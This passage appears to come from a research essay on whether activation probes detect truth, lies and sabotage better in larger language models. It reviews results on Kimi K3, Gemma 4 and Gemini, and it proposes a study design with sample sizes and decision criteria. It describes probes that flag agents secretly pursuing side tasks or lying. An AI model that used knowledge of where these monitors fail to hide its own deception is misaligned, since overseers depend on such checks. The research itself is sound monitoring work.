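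One way to avoid these problems is to give every model the same transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with FIBS, a set of 163,016 conversations in which a false statement usually contradicts something earlier in the same text. The test doesn't require knowledge of obscure facts, and the labels are the same for every model. By comparing the labels with another model's judgments, they estimate that 0.74% are wrong. However, such a test partly measures whether a model detects contradictions in a text, so it complements a test of stored facts but can't replace one.

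### Who can run the test?

Researchers outside the big laboratories can already probe very large models. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The weights became public in July 2026, and the company says K3 is the first open model in its size class (Yicai, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues had tested two of its predecessors, K2.5 and K2.6, which followed the one-trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

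On Kimi K3, the largest model, linear probes on the last token scored 0.89 in a test of whether an agent had secretly pursued a side task, while two probes that combine many tokens and layers scored 0.98. On the other large models, all the probes scored within 0.05 of each other. Someone using only last-token linear probes might have reported that the largest model encodes falsehood less clearly.

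These experiments detect lies and sabotage, usually by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The size comparisons on plain factual statements described earlier stop at 72B. So researchers can run experiments on the largest open models, but nobody seems to have published the simpler one, with plain factual statements, on them.

Cooney and colleagues come closest to measuring a broad trend. Across 31 open models, all four of their lie detectors, including two activation probes, did better on more capable models. But they measured capability by a benchmark index, which is a poor stand-in for size because models as different in size as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B both have an index of 14. Within one family, the two probes can give completely different results. The table gives their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) on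 Google's Gemma 4.

| Gemma 4 model | Probe on the answer | Probe on a "did you lie?" reply |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 26B (4B active) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The first probe improves at every step, and the second gets worse from E4B onwards. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The decline may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, and measuring AUROC at each size would test this.

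The developers of closed models don't give the public access to activations, but they clearly have the means to run such tests themselves. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini in public use. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers built from whole language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the model computes its activations anyway.

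There is much less evidence about truth or lying in closed models. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which deception probes did poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A result from one model can't show a trend, and the poor performance could be due to the probe or the data.

A developer could run a public set of statements through several sizes of one closed model family and publish AUROC and d′ by layer, giving the sizes only as ratios. This would not require releasing weights or activations. Outsiders would have to trust that the developer ran the test as described, unless an independent evaluator ran it.

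### A study design

The study asks whether separation still grows beyond about 8B parameters when knowledge stays fixed. It needs families with several sizes above that point.

| Family | Sizes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Seven, from 0.5B to 72B | Check the continued rise that Wu and Wei found |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | Find out whether the anomaly at 70B continues |
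| Qwen3.5 | 2B, 9B, 27B, 122B, 397B | Extend the range |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | Check the methods at the largest open size |

The two largest Qwen3.5 models, 122B and 397B, activate only 10 and 17 billion parameters per token, so going from 27B to 122B increases total size but decreases active size. Going from 122B to 397B increases both, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. The 9B and 397B models also provide an unusually good control for width, because both have 4,096-dimensional activations.

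The main set would consist of facts that every model from 7B upwards knows. A model would count as knowing a fact if it accepted the true version and rejected the false one in each of three wordings. If its guesses were independent, it would pass on about one unknown fact in 64. Models below 7B would take the same test, but their scores wouldn't count towards the conclusion because they would partly reflect missing knowledge.

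The study would train probes on affirmative and negated statements about half the kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals, and test them on the other half. The test items would take four forms: plain statements, compound statements, six-item lists with graded claims, and rewordings. For rewordings, the study would use both a fixed probe and one retrained on reworded text. It would use a pilot on a mid-sized model from another family to set the difficulty so that AUROC falls between 0.7 and 0.9.

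Three smaller datasets would supplement the main one. The first would contain obscure facts, not filtered by whether the models know them, to show how much extra knowledge contributes to the trend. The second would cover events from after the models' training, to identify probes that track plausibility rather than truth. The third would contain common misconceptions, to test whether probes track truth or how widely a claim is believed.

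With n true and n false statements, the squared standard error of d′ is roughly

SE² = (2 + d′²/4) / n.

For a d′ of 1.3 and 4,000 statements of each kind, the standard error is 0.025 for one model and about 0.035 for the difference between two. Llama's step from 70B to 405B is 2.5 doublings, so the gain per doubling would have a 95% interval of about ±0.03. Repeating the training on different samples would show how much the choice of training data adds to this uncertainty.

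People who don't know the probes' scores should check at least 500 statements from each test. If they find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%. They shouldn't check only the statements that the largest model's probe gets "wrong", because correcting only those would favour that model.

Layers, tokens and penalties would follow the controls already described, and the format of the text would also have to be the same throughout or tested separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied probes trained on bare statements to the same kind of statements in chat format, and AUROC was 0.99 for Qwen3-8B but 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B. This difference could be mistaken for a reversal, but it can't be attributed to size because there is only one model from each family.

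Researchers should fix the criteria before they see the results. Wu and Wei's law for Qwen2.5 implies that d′ rises by about 0.11 per doubling of model size at large sizes, so a gain of 0.05 per doubling, slightly less than half of that, is a reasonable threshold between a plateau and a rise.

| Result above 8B, on facts all these models know | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the gain per doubling is above 0.05 in at least two families | Continued rise |
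| The whole interval is between −0.05 and 0.05 over two successive steps, AUROC is below 0.9, and more training labels don't help | Plateau |
| The whole interval is below −0.05 over two successive steps or in two families, even with retrained probes | Reversal |
| Fixed probes get worse but retrained ones don't | The truth direction changes with wording; the information remains |
| Scores rise on the obscure facts but not on the known ones | Larger models know more but don't encode truth better |

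Any other result would leave the question open. Each of the four forms of statement should be judged separately, because an average could hide a rise on compound statements and a fall on reworded ones. For Llama, results from the 405B model would be decisive. If retrained probes do badly on reworded text at 70B but recover at 405B, the anomaly is specific to the 70B model. If they do even worse at 405B, it is the start of a trend.
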